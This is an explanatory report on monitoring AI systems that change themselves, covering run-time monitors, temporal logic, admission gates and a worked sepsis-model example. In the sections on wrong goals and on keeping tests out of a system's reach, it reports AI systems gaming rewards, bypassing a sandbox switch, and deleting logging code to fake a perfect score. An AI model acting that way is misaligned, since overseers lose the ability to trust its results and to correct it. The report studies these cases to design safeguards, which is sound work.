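# Monitoring learning systems that change themselves while they run

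## Systems that change themselves, and what it means to monitor them

A self-modifying system is a learning system whose later behaviour depends on changes it made to its own weights, memory, instructions or code while in use. Monitoring one means watching it as it changes and reporting when its behaviour departs from the goals or ethical limits that people set for it. A locked model stays as it was at approval until people replace it. Most methods for checking software and medical devices were developed for locked products and are based on the assumption that the system in use is the same one that was tested.

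### What a system can change about itself

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Updating them while the model is in use, which researchers call continual learning, is already routine in consumer software. Yandex Music, a streaming service, trains its recommender on listeners' plays, skips and likes and updates the live system's weights every ten minutes, according to the Sona team's *Sona Technical Report* (2026). *TAGR* (2026) describes a similar loop at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, for live-stream advertising that reaches more than 400 million people a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) explains how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on users' reactions to it and releases a new version as often as every five hours.

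A system can also change while its weights stay fixed. A language model's output depends on the text it receives, so a stored note that the software loads at every session alters the model's behaviour for as long as the note is kept. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, writes itself notes from users' corrections and preferences and loads them at the start of every conversation. According to the company's documentation, the model treats these notes as context, not enforced rules. A note against deleting files would make deletion less likely but would not block it.

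Some agents can also edit their own instructions. OpenClaw, a personal-assistant agent with access to its user's messages and files, comes with a template for the file that sets its manner and boundaries. In the template, the agent is encouraged to update that file as it learns and asked to tell the user when it does. The file also contains the rule against leaking private material, so the agent may rewrite both that rule and the one about disclosing its edits.

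AlphaEvolve is the best-known example of a system that rewrites code. *CoEvolve* (2026) describes it as improving algorithms step by step by changing their code directly. The rewritten code is usually a program for some outside task. Agents that edit their own code exist mainly as research systems under test.

The mildest form of helping to build a successor overlaps with weight updating. *ENGRAM* (2026) lists methods in which a model produces the material for its own next round of training. In STaR, the model generates solutions and is trained on those that pass a filter. In SEAL, it writes the edits that then update its parameters. In the strongest form, a system would design or program the training run of a separate new model. This is difficult to monitor because the changed behaviour appears in a system that nobody has attached a monitor to yet.

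*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower definition. It requires that a change persist, that it come from the agent's own experience, and that the agent initiate some of the learning, though it includes early systems that don't fully meet these conditions. It classes retraining on a fixed schedule as "passive". This distinction matters less for monitoring, because a scheduled update can damage a model as badly as a self-initiated one. The survey also describes fully autonomous self-evolution as an aspiration, not the current norm. That fits the products above, since people at Yandex and Cursor built the loop and chose what it rewards.

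Medical models on the market are generally locked after authorisation, so they do not keep learning in use, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for governing medical models that retrain. It counts more than 1,500 devices with machine learning that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had allowed onto the market by June 2026. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* reports that China does not allow devices to continue learning in use, and *A decade of review in global regulation and research* notes that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. In the European Union, the cost of a new assessment after each significant change often leads manufacturers to sell a static model, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*.

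American manufacturers can avoid repeated applications by using a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which is authorised with a device and lists permitted later changes and how the manufacturer will test each. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for only 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4%. These 43 devices do not necessarily learn by themselves, because the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) covers changes that people make by hand as well as those that software makes automatically.

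### A sepsis model that retrains every month

An invented case shows what is at stake when a medical model does keep learning. A group of hospitals runs a model that reads vital signs and laboratory results and flags patients who may be developing sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The model retrains itself every month on the latest records. The hospitals treat 400 sepsis cases a month. At the start, the model's sensitivity, the share of true cases that it flags, is 88%, so it flags 352 of the 400 and misses 48. Its specificity, the share of patients without sepsis that it does not flag, is 85%, so it needlessly flags 15 of every 100 patients without sepsis.

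The goal is to flag sepsis early enough for treatment to help, without so many needless flags that clinicians stop acting on them. The system must also respect two ethical limits, even when breaching one would serve the goal: no patient group may fall far behind the rest, and no treatment may be withheld without a clinician.

Changes that look like improvements can push a system towards either limit. Retraining could raise overall sensitivity by improving it for the largest group while it falls for a small one. An update that withheld antibiotics from low-scoring patients might well reduce needless treatment. The first limit also leaves "far" undefined. In the sepsis experiments by Afdideh and colleagues, sensitivity differed by as much as 12 percentage points between age groups or between the sexes without breaching any fairness threshold in their set-up, but another hospital might not accept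 a gap that large.

### Three causes that look alike from outside

Suppose that one month the model's sensitivity drops to 80%. It now flags 320 of the 400 cases, so 32 more patients than before get no warning. The drop in sensitivity alone is not enough to identify the cause.

The model's inputs may have changed. For example, a laboratory might switch to an instrument that reports on a different scale, or the group might take over a hospital with older patients. The model works exactly as it did last month but no longer suits the inputs it receives. This happens to locked models too.

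Or the system may have changed while the patients stayed much the same. The latest retraining may have used records in which sepsis cases diagnosed late were still labelled "no sepsis", so the new version learned from wrong labels.

Or the stated goal may have been wrong from the start. Perhaps the hospitals chose a training score that penalizes needless flags too heavily. Each retraining would then improve the score a little by flagging fewer people, even though nothing in the system had broken.

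Afdideh and colleagues simulated the first two situations with a sepsis classifier that they retrained in rounds. They used a drift score that runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far incoming data differ from a reference. In one round, they contaminated the training data with records from another hospital but kept the incoming data clean. The drift score stayed at 0, but sensitivity fell to 0.702, compared with 0.723 for the first version. In the next round, they distorted the scale of the measurements for 100 patients. The drift score jumped to 1, and the version already released failed on that batch. The experiment shows that the two causes affect the drift score differently, but because both disturbances were synthetic, it gives little evidence of how often either occurs in hospitals.

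Cursor's model Composer provides two examples of a wrong goal in a product in use. Composer calls tools, for instance to read a file, and Cursor's engineers at first discarded training examples in which the call was invalid. Jackson and colleagues report that the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because the reward did not penalise it for code it hadn't written, and the rate of editing fell. In both cases the training process worked as built, and the engineers had to change the reward.

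It is important to distinguish the causes because they have different remedies. If the world has changed, the remedy is to repair the data feed or retrain on the new conditions. If an update was bad, the remedy is to go back to the previous version. Neither remedy fixes a wrong goal for long, because more training on the same score pushes the model further in the same direction. One way to separate the causes is to test the old and new versions on both old and new patients. If last month's version also does badly on this month's patients, that points to a change in the world. If this month's version does badly on last month's patients, that points to the update. A wrong goal can also produce the second result, but then the training score will usually have gone up while sensitivity went down. All of this requires someone to have kept the old version and the old cases.

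One cause can also lead to another. The contaminated round began with data from a different hospital, which is a change in the world. The system then changed when the model trained on those data.

### What a monitor does

A run-time monitor is a program or person that observes a system in operation and reports whether stated conditions hold. It works from a trace, the recorded sequence of the system's inputs, internal events and actions. People first write the conditions down as a specification, which may differ from what they intended. Engineers then set up the system to record the relevant events, and the monitor compares the trace with the specification and gives a verdict. To check the limit on withholding treatment, the monitor would need a trace that includes each decision to withhold and any earlier confirmation by a clinician for the same patient. If the software never records confirmations,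 no monitor can check the limit.

A monitor can raise a false alarm when there is no deviation, or it can miss a deviation that did occur. In the sepsis case, these errors are easy to confuse with the model's own, because the model raises flags about patients while the monitor raises alarms about the model. A model with 85% specificity is expected to raise some needless flags, so a needless flag is not by itself a reason for an alarm.

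A more sensitive monitor generally misses fewer problems but raises more false alarms, and the balance between the two depends on the amount of data. When Afdideh and colleagues tested their drift score on real records from two hospitals, at a threshold of 0.30, it raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. It caught every batch of at least 500 patients from the other hospital but missed some smaller ones. More data does not help when the specification repeats a mistake in the system's goal, because the monitor will then report no problem while the system does something nobody wanted.

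Verification before release examines how one version would behave, either by mathematical proof over every possible input or, for most learned models, by tests on a chosen sample. It can therefore cover situations that have not yet arisen and stop a bad product before it reaches anyone. Run-time monitoring covers only what actually happens, but it applies to whichever version is running.

### Why one approval does not cover later versions

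Gao and colleagues describe self-change as Πⱼ₊₁ = f(Πⱼ, τⱼ, rⱼ). Here Πⱼ is the system after j updates, τⱼ is the record of what it did, rⱼ is the feedback it received, and f is the procedure that turns these into the next version. Reviewers examine Π₀ when they approve the system. After a year of monthly retraining, the hospitals are running Π₁₂, whose behaviour depends on twelve months of patients and outcomes that did not exist at the time of approval. Even if the reviewers had known f exactly, they could not have said what the model would learn from them.

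Device law has the same gap. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes a scheme in which the FDA evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged. Regulators mostly respond by asking for a new review after a big enough change. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification" unless the provider defined the change in advance, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not settle how detailed that definition must be. China treats retraining on new data as a major change if it produces a statistically significant difference in performance from the registered version, which, read literally, includes improvements.

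Under a PCCP, reviewers approve the procedure for changing the system rather than each version. They agree in advance which changes may happen and which tests each must pass, so in the formula they approve f together with a filter on its results. This is an advance, but it covers only changes that someone foresaw. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an authorised plan does not give blanket permission for autonomous learning. Frequent updates also make it hard for people to review each version. A committee can keep up with monthly retraining, but not with a recommender that receives new weights every ten minutes and so goes through up to 144 versions a day.

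### Three places to watch

The earliest chance to catch a deviation is before a change takes effect. An admission test is a check that a proposed change must pass before it becomes lasting. Only at this stage can a monitor stop a bad update before it reaches any patient, and easily run the old and new versions on identical cases. In the contaminated round of the AEGIS experiment, the inputs looked normal, so a monitor of incoming data could not have caught the problem. The admission test showed that sensitivity had fallen on a fixed set of test cases, so the new version went to clinicians for review.

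Monitoring a system during operation catches problems that the test cases did not contain. When Afdideh and colleagues distorted the incoming measurements, the newly trained version passed its admission test while a separate alarm indicated that the version in use was at risk. The new version passed with a sensitivity of 0.697, lower than the 0.702 that had sent the previous candidate to review, so the episode is better evidence for keeping the two signals separate than for the quality of the test. Operation is also when people respond to the system. Cursor tests every new version of Composer before release, but it found the decline in editing through monitoring. For the limit on withheld treatment, an alarm during operation can still help the patient concerned.

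Some problems can be detected only with data gathered over weeks or months. Whether an unflagged patient had sepsis may become clear only when someone reviews the chart, days or weeks afterwards. Small groups also take longer to assess. A group that accounts for one in twenty of the month's 400 cases contributes only 20, so a single missed patient lowers its sensitivity by five percentage points and the monthly figure is mostly noise. Combining several months may show a gap that a single month could not. Slow decline is also hard to detect from month to month. If sensitivity falls by half a percentage point with each monthly update, each update adds about two missed cases in 400, too few for an admission test of ordinary size to detect. After a year, the hospitals are missing 24 more patients every month than when they began.

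## Writing goals and ethical limits as conditions a monitor can check

Each of the three places to watch needs a written condition to check the system against, and the hospitals' two ethical limits are not yet specific enough to serve as conditions. For example, "No patient group may fall far behind the rest" doesn't specify which groups, how far or over what period. To make an aim checkable, people have to decide which recorded events count, what the threshold is, what period to measure over and which exceptions to allow.

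*Monitoring AI systems* (Onnes, 2022) argues that learning normal behaviour from past data, as banks do to spot credit-card fraud, is not enough, because a model of normal behaviour describes what happened and not what people want. Suppose a system learns to recommend treatments from several hospitals' records and is then used in one hospital with its own protocols. Its recommendations can be accurate by the standard of its training and still break the local protocol. Learning the standard from data would only produce a second model much like the first, so people have to write their expectations down separately.

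### The two limits of the sepsis model

The limit on withholding treatment is the easier one. The monitor tracks two events, a withholding, when the software cancels, delays or blocks an order for antibiotics, and a confirmation, when a clinician signs off on that decision for the same patient. The threshold is zero because a single unconfirmed withholding is a breach. A signature from last week should not cover a decision made today, so the hospitals might accept only confirmations from the preceding hour. They may also want an exception for known allergies, under which the software holds the drug at once and pages a clinician within ten minutes. That exception loosens the limit, so the hospitals should decide on it openly rather than leave it to whoever programs the monitor.

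The limit on patient groups requires more choices. A workable version might require that, over the last six months with completed chart reviews, no listed group's sensitivity be more than 10 percentage points below that of all other patients. Using six months of data reduces the effect of chance in small groups. For a group with 20 cases a month and a true sensitivity of 88%, chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by about 7 points. Over six months, the group contributes 120 cases and the typical error falls to about 3 points, so chance alone is unlikely to produce a 10-point gap. However, a sudden drop takes months to show fully. For groups with fewer than 100 cases in the period, the monitor should report no verdict rather than a pass.

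Even this version can be met without helping the group that is behind. If retraining lowered everyone else's sensitivity from 88% to 78%, a group already at 78% would no longer be behind, and the monitor would report that the hospitals had met their fairness limit. The hospitals can prevent this by adding a minimum, for example that no group's sensitivity may fall below 80%.

### What a finite record can settle

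Temporal logic is a notation for statements about the order of events. It adds a few symbols to ordinary logic: G means "at every point in the trace", F means "now or at some later point", and P means "now or at some earlier point". The limit on withholding treatment then becomes, for each patient:

G (withhold → P confirm)

Whenever the software withholds treatment, a clinician must already have confirmed the decision. To require that confirmation within the past hour, P ("at some point in the past") is replaced with "at some point in the last 60 minutes".

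A monitor has to judge such a formula before the trace is complete. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) points out that an observer at run time has only the finite beginning of a behaviour that may go on without end. Bollig's lecture notes, *Runtime Verification* (2026), therefore use three verdicts: "satisfied" if the condition holds however the trace continues, "violated" if it fails however the trace continues, and "not yet known" otherwise.

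A condition of the form "never do X" is permanently violated the first time the system does X. One unconfirmed withholding at ten past two is enough, because nothing that happens afterwards can undo it. However long the system complies, the monitor cannot report "satisfied", since the next withholding could be the first breach. If the monitor has reported no violation, that means only that there has been no breach so far. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement* (2018) describes a finer scheme that labels this situation "presumably true".

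By contrast, a monitor can confirm that a rule of the form "eventually do Y" has been met, but not that it has been broken. If the hospitals require that a clinician audit the model at some point, the first audit proves compliance. Ten years without an audit don't prove a violation, because the audit could still take place. If the rule sets a deadline, the monitor can detect a violation once the deadline passes without an audit, as the table shows.

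| Condition | Formula | Can a finite trace prove a breach? | Can it prove compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No withholding without an earlier confirmation | G (withhold → P confirm) | Yes | No |
| A clinician audits the model at some point | F audit | No | Yes |
| Clinicians go on auditing the model for ever | G F audit | No | No |
| A clinician audits the model within 30 days | F (within 30 days) audit | Yes | Yes |
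| Another audit always follows within 30 days | G F (within 30 days) audit | Yes | No |

Bollig calls a condition monitorable if, whatever the monitor has observed so far, some continuation would still lead to a definite verdict. The third condition in the table fails this test. So does the rule that a clinician must eventually review every withheld treatment, because an overdue review can always still arrive and a new withholding can always follow the last review. A monitor for such a rule would report "not yet known" forever. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) stresses that this verdict covers two situations, one in which further observation could settle the question and one in which it never could. The monitor's output is the same in both, but an algorithm can tell them apart before monitoring begins.

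The questions a monitor can settle also depend on what it can observe. Bollig describes small artificial systems in which the error itself is invisible. In one, a visible change always follows soon after the error, so an observer can infer the error. In another, the visible change always comes but may take any length of time, so its absence never shows that no error has occurred. In a third, the error causes no visible change. A missed sepsis case is like the error in the first system if staff review every chart within a month, and like the error in the third if nobody reviews the charts of patients the model did not flag.

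Bollig also proves that a definite verdict never changes as the trace grows, assuming nobody edits the trace. But hospital staff correct records, and a chart review can change "no sepsis" to "sepsis" three weeks later, so the group limit above uses only months with completed reviews.

### Rules that clinicians and lawyers can read

Few nurses, lawyers or ethicists write temporal logic. SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) give them a format close to English: when an event occurs, the system must respond in a stated way within a stated time, unless some condition holds, in which case it must do something else. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply the format to a robot that helps people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are,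 in plain words:

- When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is lying on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Suppose a user falls and refuses help, and the smoke alarm sounds thirty seconds later. The first rule requires the robot to call within two minutes, but the second forbids a call for another three and a half, so the robot cannot obey both. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and they conflict only when events come in a particular order, so Calinescu and colleagues translate the rules into a formal model and use software to search for such cases. They fix this conflict by cutting the ban on calling to one minute, which leaves time to report the fire.

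Checking a design against the formal rules can also reveal flaws before anyone builds it. In one version, the robot was slow to stop fetching ingredients for a meal after the user fell. The checking tool returned a trace in which five ticks of a one-minute clock passed between the fall and the call, one more than the rule allows.

Chains of exceptions are easy to get wrong. *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (2026) discusses a rule under which a robot opens the curtains on request, unless the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed, in which case it opens them anyway. If programmers translate "unless" as a logical "or", the result depends on whether they chain the exceptions or attach each one to the main rule.

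*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that assists patients with diabetes in a rehabilitation centre. At mealtimes, the robot reminds a patient who is not ready that it is time to eat. This rule has three exceptions, in this order. If the patient is asleep, the robot gently wakes them. If the patient is in REM sleep, it lets them sleep and informs a nurse. If the patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar), it alerts a nurse.

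In De Sanctis and colleagues' formal definition, an exception takes effect only if all the earlier ones also hold. Read literally, the rule then means that a patient who is awake and at risk of hypoglycaemia gets a reminder to eat, but the nurse is not alerted. In the version of SLEEC that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the outermost exception that holds determines the response, so the nurse would be alerted under the same wording. De Sanctis and colleagues note, about a similar exercise rule, that the robot's main program should handle severe physical problems. Still, staff who approve only the English text cannot see the difference between the two definitions, so they should also approve worked cases, such as the awake patient with low blood sugar.

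A consistent set of rules may still be a poor one. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) shows how to translate SLEEC rules for standard reasoning software, but its ethical statement calls a review of the whole system essential.

### Fixed limits and negotiated preferences

All these rules assume that people can agree beforehand on what the system should do. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and colleagues, 2026) argues that often they can't. The paper starts from the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard ethics, the non-negotiable constraints of law, regulation and safety, and soft ethics, the choices that remain open within those constraints. Its example is an environmental monitoring drone, which must obey airspace rules as a matter of hard ethics. How much the drone may disturb wildlife or intrude on residents'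 privacy to collect better data is a question of soft ethics, and the acceptable answer varies with the season, the place and the people affected.

Autili and colleagues propose that the system gather such preferences while it runs, negotiate between the people concerned and revise the result as circumstances change, within the hard limits. Designers would then specify how the system collects, updates and enforces preferences instead of fixing the preferences in advance. In the sepsis case, the limit on withholding treatment is hard, while the number of needless flags a ward accepts in return for fewer missed cases is a soft preference. A well-staffed intensive care unit may choose a different number from a crowded general ward.

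The proposal is a research agenda without a working solution. Its open questions include how to stop people from manipulating the preferences and how to represent those who cannot take part, such as a sedated patient with sepsis. Van de Poel (2023), in *AI, Control and Unintended Consequences*, objects more generally to building moral reasoning into machines, because nobody yet knows how to do it and the added complexity may well produce more unintended consequences. This objection is weaker against the proposal by Autili and colleagues, which keeps the hard limits out of the negotiation, than against a machine that sets its own limits.

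Negotiation makes monitoring harder because the standard can change along with the system, and a change in the standard can make an apparent breach disappear. The hospitals would have to date every change of preference, record who agreed to it, and judge each action by the version in force at the time. They can get much of the benefit at less risk by having each ward's staff renegotiate the balance of flags and misses at set intervals, without involving the model.

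### Checks inside the agent and outside it

*Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2020) builds checks into the agent itself. Before the agent acts, it looks for higher-level rules that allow or forbid the action in its current role and context. Other constraints specify conditions that must always, never or eventually hold between two points in time, and can include a repair for violations. One constraint makes the agent drop any goal it has formed that does not fit its designer's intentions or its user's interests. Checking this constraint requires access to the agent's goals, which an outside monitor limited to inputs and outputs does not have.

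The method works only if a monitor can read the system's goals. Costantini's agents are logic programs that state their goals explicitly, but the sepsis model is a set of weights with no stated goal. A second weakness matters more for self-modifying systems, because an agent that can edit its own instructions may also be able to edit the check. OpenClaw's rule about disclosing edits, for example, is in a file that the agent can edit. Costantini also allows the agent to learn what counts as ethical in a given context. That could help it refuse an action that its designers wrongly built in, but it also means that the standard changes along with the system being tested.

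Onnes places the monitor outside the agent, with expectations that people write. De Sanctis and colleagues wrap the robot in separate software that can also enforce the rules. An outside check keeps working when the agent changes, but it covers only what the agent exposes. Internal and external monitoring combine well if the agent reports its goals and decisions while a system it cannot alter stores the conditions and checks whether they are met. For the sepsis model, the check on withheld treatment belongs in the software that handles drug orders, because the monthly retraining does not change that software.

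The timing of a check matters wherever it is placed. Costantini's constraints are checked at intervals, and she points out that a resource can fall below its minimum and recover between two checks. She suggests checking more often or setting the minimum higher than strictly necessary. The hospitals can avoid this problem by running the check for withheld treatment every time treatment is withheld. A monthly check is enough for the gap between patient groups, which changes slowly.

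### How a specification fails

A monitor that works perfectly can still give the wrong verdict, because it compares the system's behaviour with what people wrote, which may not be what they meant. The care robot's rule about falls, for example, allowed it to call for help only if the user assented. The rule was meant to respect the user's autonomy, which no sensor can measure, so assent served as a proxy. Because an unconscious person cannot assent, the rule barred the robot from calling for help when help was most urgent, and a monitor would have reported a prompt call as a violation. Calinescu and colleagues found the fault with a tool that tests whether a set of rules blocks something the robot is there to do. Under their new rule, the robot accepts a refusal only from someone who is responsive, so it must also be able to ask "Are you okay?" and recognise an answer.

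The sepsis condition also uses a proxy. The trace records only a clinician's click, which the condition takes as a sign that the clinician has judged the request. If clinicians start approving every request within two seconds, the software will still meet the condition, but patients will lose the protection it was supposed to give them.

Other specifications fail because they leave something out, as when a staffing target omits patient welfare. De Sanctis and colleagues treat a robot as behaving ethically when its state triggers none of the rules, provided that the rules are complete. That assumption weakens when a system changes itself, because an agent that writes itself a new tool can act in ways that no existing rule covers and the monitor therefore doesn't flag.

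A rule that is right when people write it can also become wrong later. If the hospitals adopt a new definition of sepsis, a monitor that still uses the old one will calculate sensitivity for the wrong patients. Van de Poel observes that the meanings of "harm" and "fair" depend on context and may change, so he would not build them permanently into a system. He would make permanent only what people need to control the system's development, such as the ability to return to an earlier version and to find out how the system changed. On this view, the hospitals should be free to revise the 10-point threshold, but no update should be able to delete the old versions of the model.

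Van de Poel also describes a failure in which the rule stays the same but the system moves away from the rule's purpose. A system embodies a value if its design serves that value under normal circumstances. If it then adapts so that it no longer does, it "disembodies" the value, even though nobody decided to give it up. Suppose the sepsis software prepares antibiotic orders for high-scoring patients and asks a clinician before it cancels one. A retrained version gives older patients lower scores, so the software prepares fewer orders for them. An order that was never prepared can't be cancelled, so nothing counts as withheld under the condition, and the monitor correctly reports no breach. The hospitals can look for this by counting the withholdings that the condition covers. If these drop from 40 a month to 3 while the patients stay much the same, someone should find out why.

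## Testing a self-made change before it takes effect

An admission test applies the written conditions to each change before it takes effect. The order of steps is the same whether the change is a new set of weights or a sentence that an agent adds to its own instructions:

1. The system proposes a change, often in response to a failure.
2. Software outside the system stores the change as provisional and keeps the old version.
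3. That software runs the changed system on past failures, to see whether the change repairs them. It also runs protected cases, past cases that the system handled well, to see whether the change has spoiled them.
4. A gate, also outside the system, compares the results with a fixed rule and accepts or rejects the change.
5. The gate tests accepted changes again later and retires any that turn out to do harm.

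For the sepsis model, the monthly retraining produces the proposal, and last month's version goes on serving patients until the gate reaches a verdict.

### Keeping the test out of the system's reach

If a system can edit the gate, the test cases or the record of results, it can pass without improving, even when nothing suggests that the model is hostile. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) had the language model GPT-4 rewrite a program that uses GPT-4 to improve other programs. A switch in the code confined the results to a sandbox, an isolated area where they could do no damage. In 10,000 rewrites, GPT-4 bypassed the sandbox 0.42% of the time, usually with a comment about efficiency. Adding a warning not to change the switch didn't lower the rate, which was 0.46% with the warning.

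A system that changes itself can cheat a test even when the checking code is hidden from it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. In a side experiment, the researchers scored the agent on how well it stopped a language model from falsely claiming to have used tools. The check relied on special markers that the agent's code wrote into a log, and the researchers hid the checking functions from the agent. One version still got a perfect score without solving the problem, by removing the code that wrote the markers. Such tricks were more frequent when the agent could see the checking functions.

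The hospitals therefore need to protect their chart-review results as carefully as they protect the gate. If the retraining software could relabel missed cases as "no sepsis", measured sensitivity would rise even if the model flagged no additional patients.

### How the Self-Healing Harness works

Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, built a gate of this kind for language-model agents. The agent writes rules for itself in ordinary language, such as to check the file path before deleting anything. Its weights stay fixed, and it has no tool for editing the evaluator, the gate, the replay cases or the record of accepted rules.

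An evaluator scores the agent's progress from 0 to 1 after each turn. Low scores are normal early in a long task, so the trigger depends on how the scores develop:

- A stall occurs when ten turns pass without a gain of at least 0.02 over the best score so far, and that best score is below 0.5.
- A drop occurs when the score falls more than 0.15 below the best so far.

An agent whose score climbs steadily from 0.10 to 0.45 triggers nothing. Staying at 0.45 for ten more turns counts as a stall, and falling from 0.70 to 0.50 counts as a drop. More detailed measures, such as whether the agent called the right tool, must confirm the failure before the Harness stores the session for replay. The agent can then read a notice about the problem and write a rule.

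The new rule is in force while the gate tests it. For each replayed session i and each measure j, the gate calculates Δⱼ(sᵢ), the score with the new rule minus the original score. It accepts the rule if both conditions hold:

- Δ is at least 0.05 on the target measure in at least one past failure.
- Δ is above −0.05 on every measure in every replayed session.

A single loss of 0.05 or more therefore leads to rejection, however large the gain elsewhere. But the gate replays at most three failures and two protected cases, so it can miss damage outside those sessions. Because sessions enter the store only after a confirmed failure, the gate never replays one that went well throughout. It protects only the things that went well in sessions where something else went wrong.

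When replay is impossible, the Harness uses a weaker test, the forward trial. It monitors the next three sessions under the new rule and accepts the rule if the original failure stops or its rate falls by at least 0.05. This test includes no protected cases, so it can't detect damage elsewhere. It is also easy to pass when there is no earlier record, because the Harness then uses a prior failure rate of 100%, and one clean session out of three is enough. For example, if a failure occurs at random in half of all sessions, a rule that has no effect on it would still pass seven times out of eight.

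A forward trial in a hospital would expose patients to an untested model. The hospital could instead let the new version score patients in the background while clinicians see only the old version's flags.

### What the gate rejected

Tayebati and colleagues ran the same agents with and without the Harness on four sets of tasks: 168 in simulated apps (AppWorld), 10 on the command line (Terminal-Bench), and 50 airline and 114 retail customer-service tasks (both from τ²-bench). Testing four models gave 16 matched pairs. Both runs in a pair used the same model, prompts, tasks and task order, and the agent attempted each task four times.

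The agents proposed 2,306 rules, of which the gate accepted 1,244 and rejected 1,062. It rejected 383 of these because of replay. In 172 of the 383 cases, the rule had not fixed the failure that prompted it. In the other 211 (55%), the rule had fixed that failure but made something else worse, lowering task completion by as much as 0.60. A gate that tested only the target failure would have accepted all 211.

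That count could be too high, because agents vary from run to run and Tayebati and colleagues did not check whether a second replay would give the same verdict. Five sessions scored on four measures give 20 comparisons. If each score had an independent 3% chance of falling by 0.05 through luck, the gate would reject a harmless rule 46% of the time. The count could also be too low, because the gate checked at most two protected cases per round. The finding is good evidence that repairs often cause damage elsewhere, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often.

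Replay also settled only 803 of the 2,306 proposals, and the forward trial settled the rest. On Terminal-Bench, where replay was impossible, the gate accepted all 70 proposed rules.

The average task-completion score was higher with the Harness in all 16 pairs, but the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in only two of them, shown in the first two rows below.

| Tasks and model | Without Harness | With Harness | 95% interval for the difference |
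|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.701 | 0.723 | +0.006 to +0.040 |
| τ²-bench retail, Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.669 | 0.701 | +0.003 to +0.061 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.658 | 0.662 | −0.01 to +0.02 |
| Terminal-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.229 | 0.375 | −0.28 to +0.52 |

These gains don't show that the gate itself helps, because the agents without the Harness learned no rules at all. Isolating the gate's effect would take a third group of agents that adopt their own rules immediately. Tayebati and colleagues name this as the main missing comparison. The Harness also raised total spending to 1.72 times the original and made runs roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

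The experiment assumes that the agent is not trying to bypass the gate. An agent that stored instructions through another channel or manipulated the evaluator would bypass it. The experiment also measures only reliability, such as completing tasks and using tools correctly, so a rule that sped up a task by disclosing private data could pass. Rules that pass individually can also cause harm in combination.

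### A retrained sepsis model at the gate

The same admission rule can work for retrained weights if it uses sets of past patients instead of sessions. Suppose the hospitals' model has been missing sepsis in patients transferred from a newly acquired hospital, and this month's retraining is meant to fix that. The gate runs the old and new versions on the same records.

| Past patients | Measure | Old version | New version | Change |
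|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred (past failures) | Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.82 | +0.12 |
| Transferred (past failures) | Specificity | 0.86 | 0.84 | −0.02 |
| General wards (protected) | Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.91 | +0.01 |
| General wards (protected) | Specificity | 0.85 | 0.86 | +0.01 |
| Over 80 (protected) | Sensitivity | 0.87 | 0.80 | −0.07 |
| Over 80 (protected) | Specificity | 0.84 | 0.85 | +0.01 |

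The target improves by 0.12, over the required 0.05, and the average of the six changes is +0.01. A gate that checked only the target or only the average would accept the new version. The Harness rule rejects it because sensitivity for patients over 80 falls by 0.07.

The rejection could still be a mistake. Suppose the records of patients over 80 include 100 sepsis cases, and the new version misses ten that the old one caught but catches three that the old one missed. If the two versions were equally good for this group, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would still occur about one time in twenty. Rejecting the new version also means that, if 50 transferred patients a month have sepsis, the old version will miss about six whom the new one would have flagged.

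*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers a way out of this dilemma. Its gate, which tests lessons that agents want to write into memory, can also narrow the conditions under which a lesson applies and test it again. The hospitals could likewise try using the new version only for transferred patients. They would need fresh cases for the second test, since they chose the narrower use after seeing the first results, and those cases should include transferred patients over 80.

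### Proof, benchmark gains and statistical evidence

The strictest standard for accepting a self-made change is mathematical proof, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in *Gödel Machines* (2003). A Gödel machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its goal, written as a utility function. It rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will increase utility. The machine may also rewrite the program that searches for proofs. According to a later overview, *2006* (2007), a proven rewrite could even destroy that program.

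Zhang and colleagues consider it impossible in practice to prove that a self-made change is an improvement without restrictive assumptions. Giving a coding agent a new testing tool, for example, may help in one set-up and confuse the agent in another. A proof would also show only that the change serves the goal as written. A Gödel machine given the reward that Cursor first used for Composer might have proved that making invalid tool calls was an improvement.

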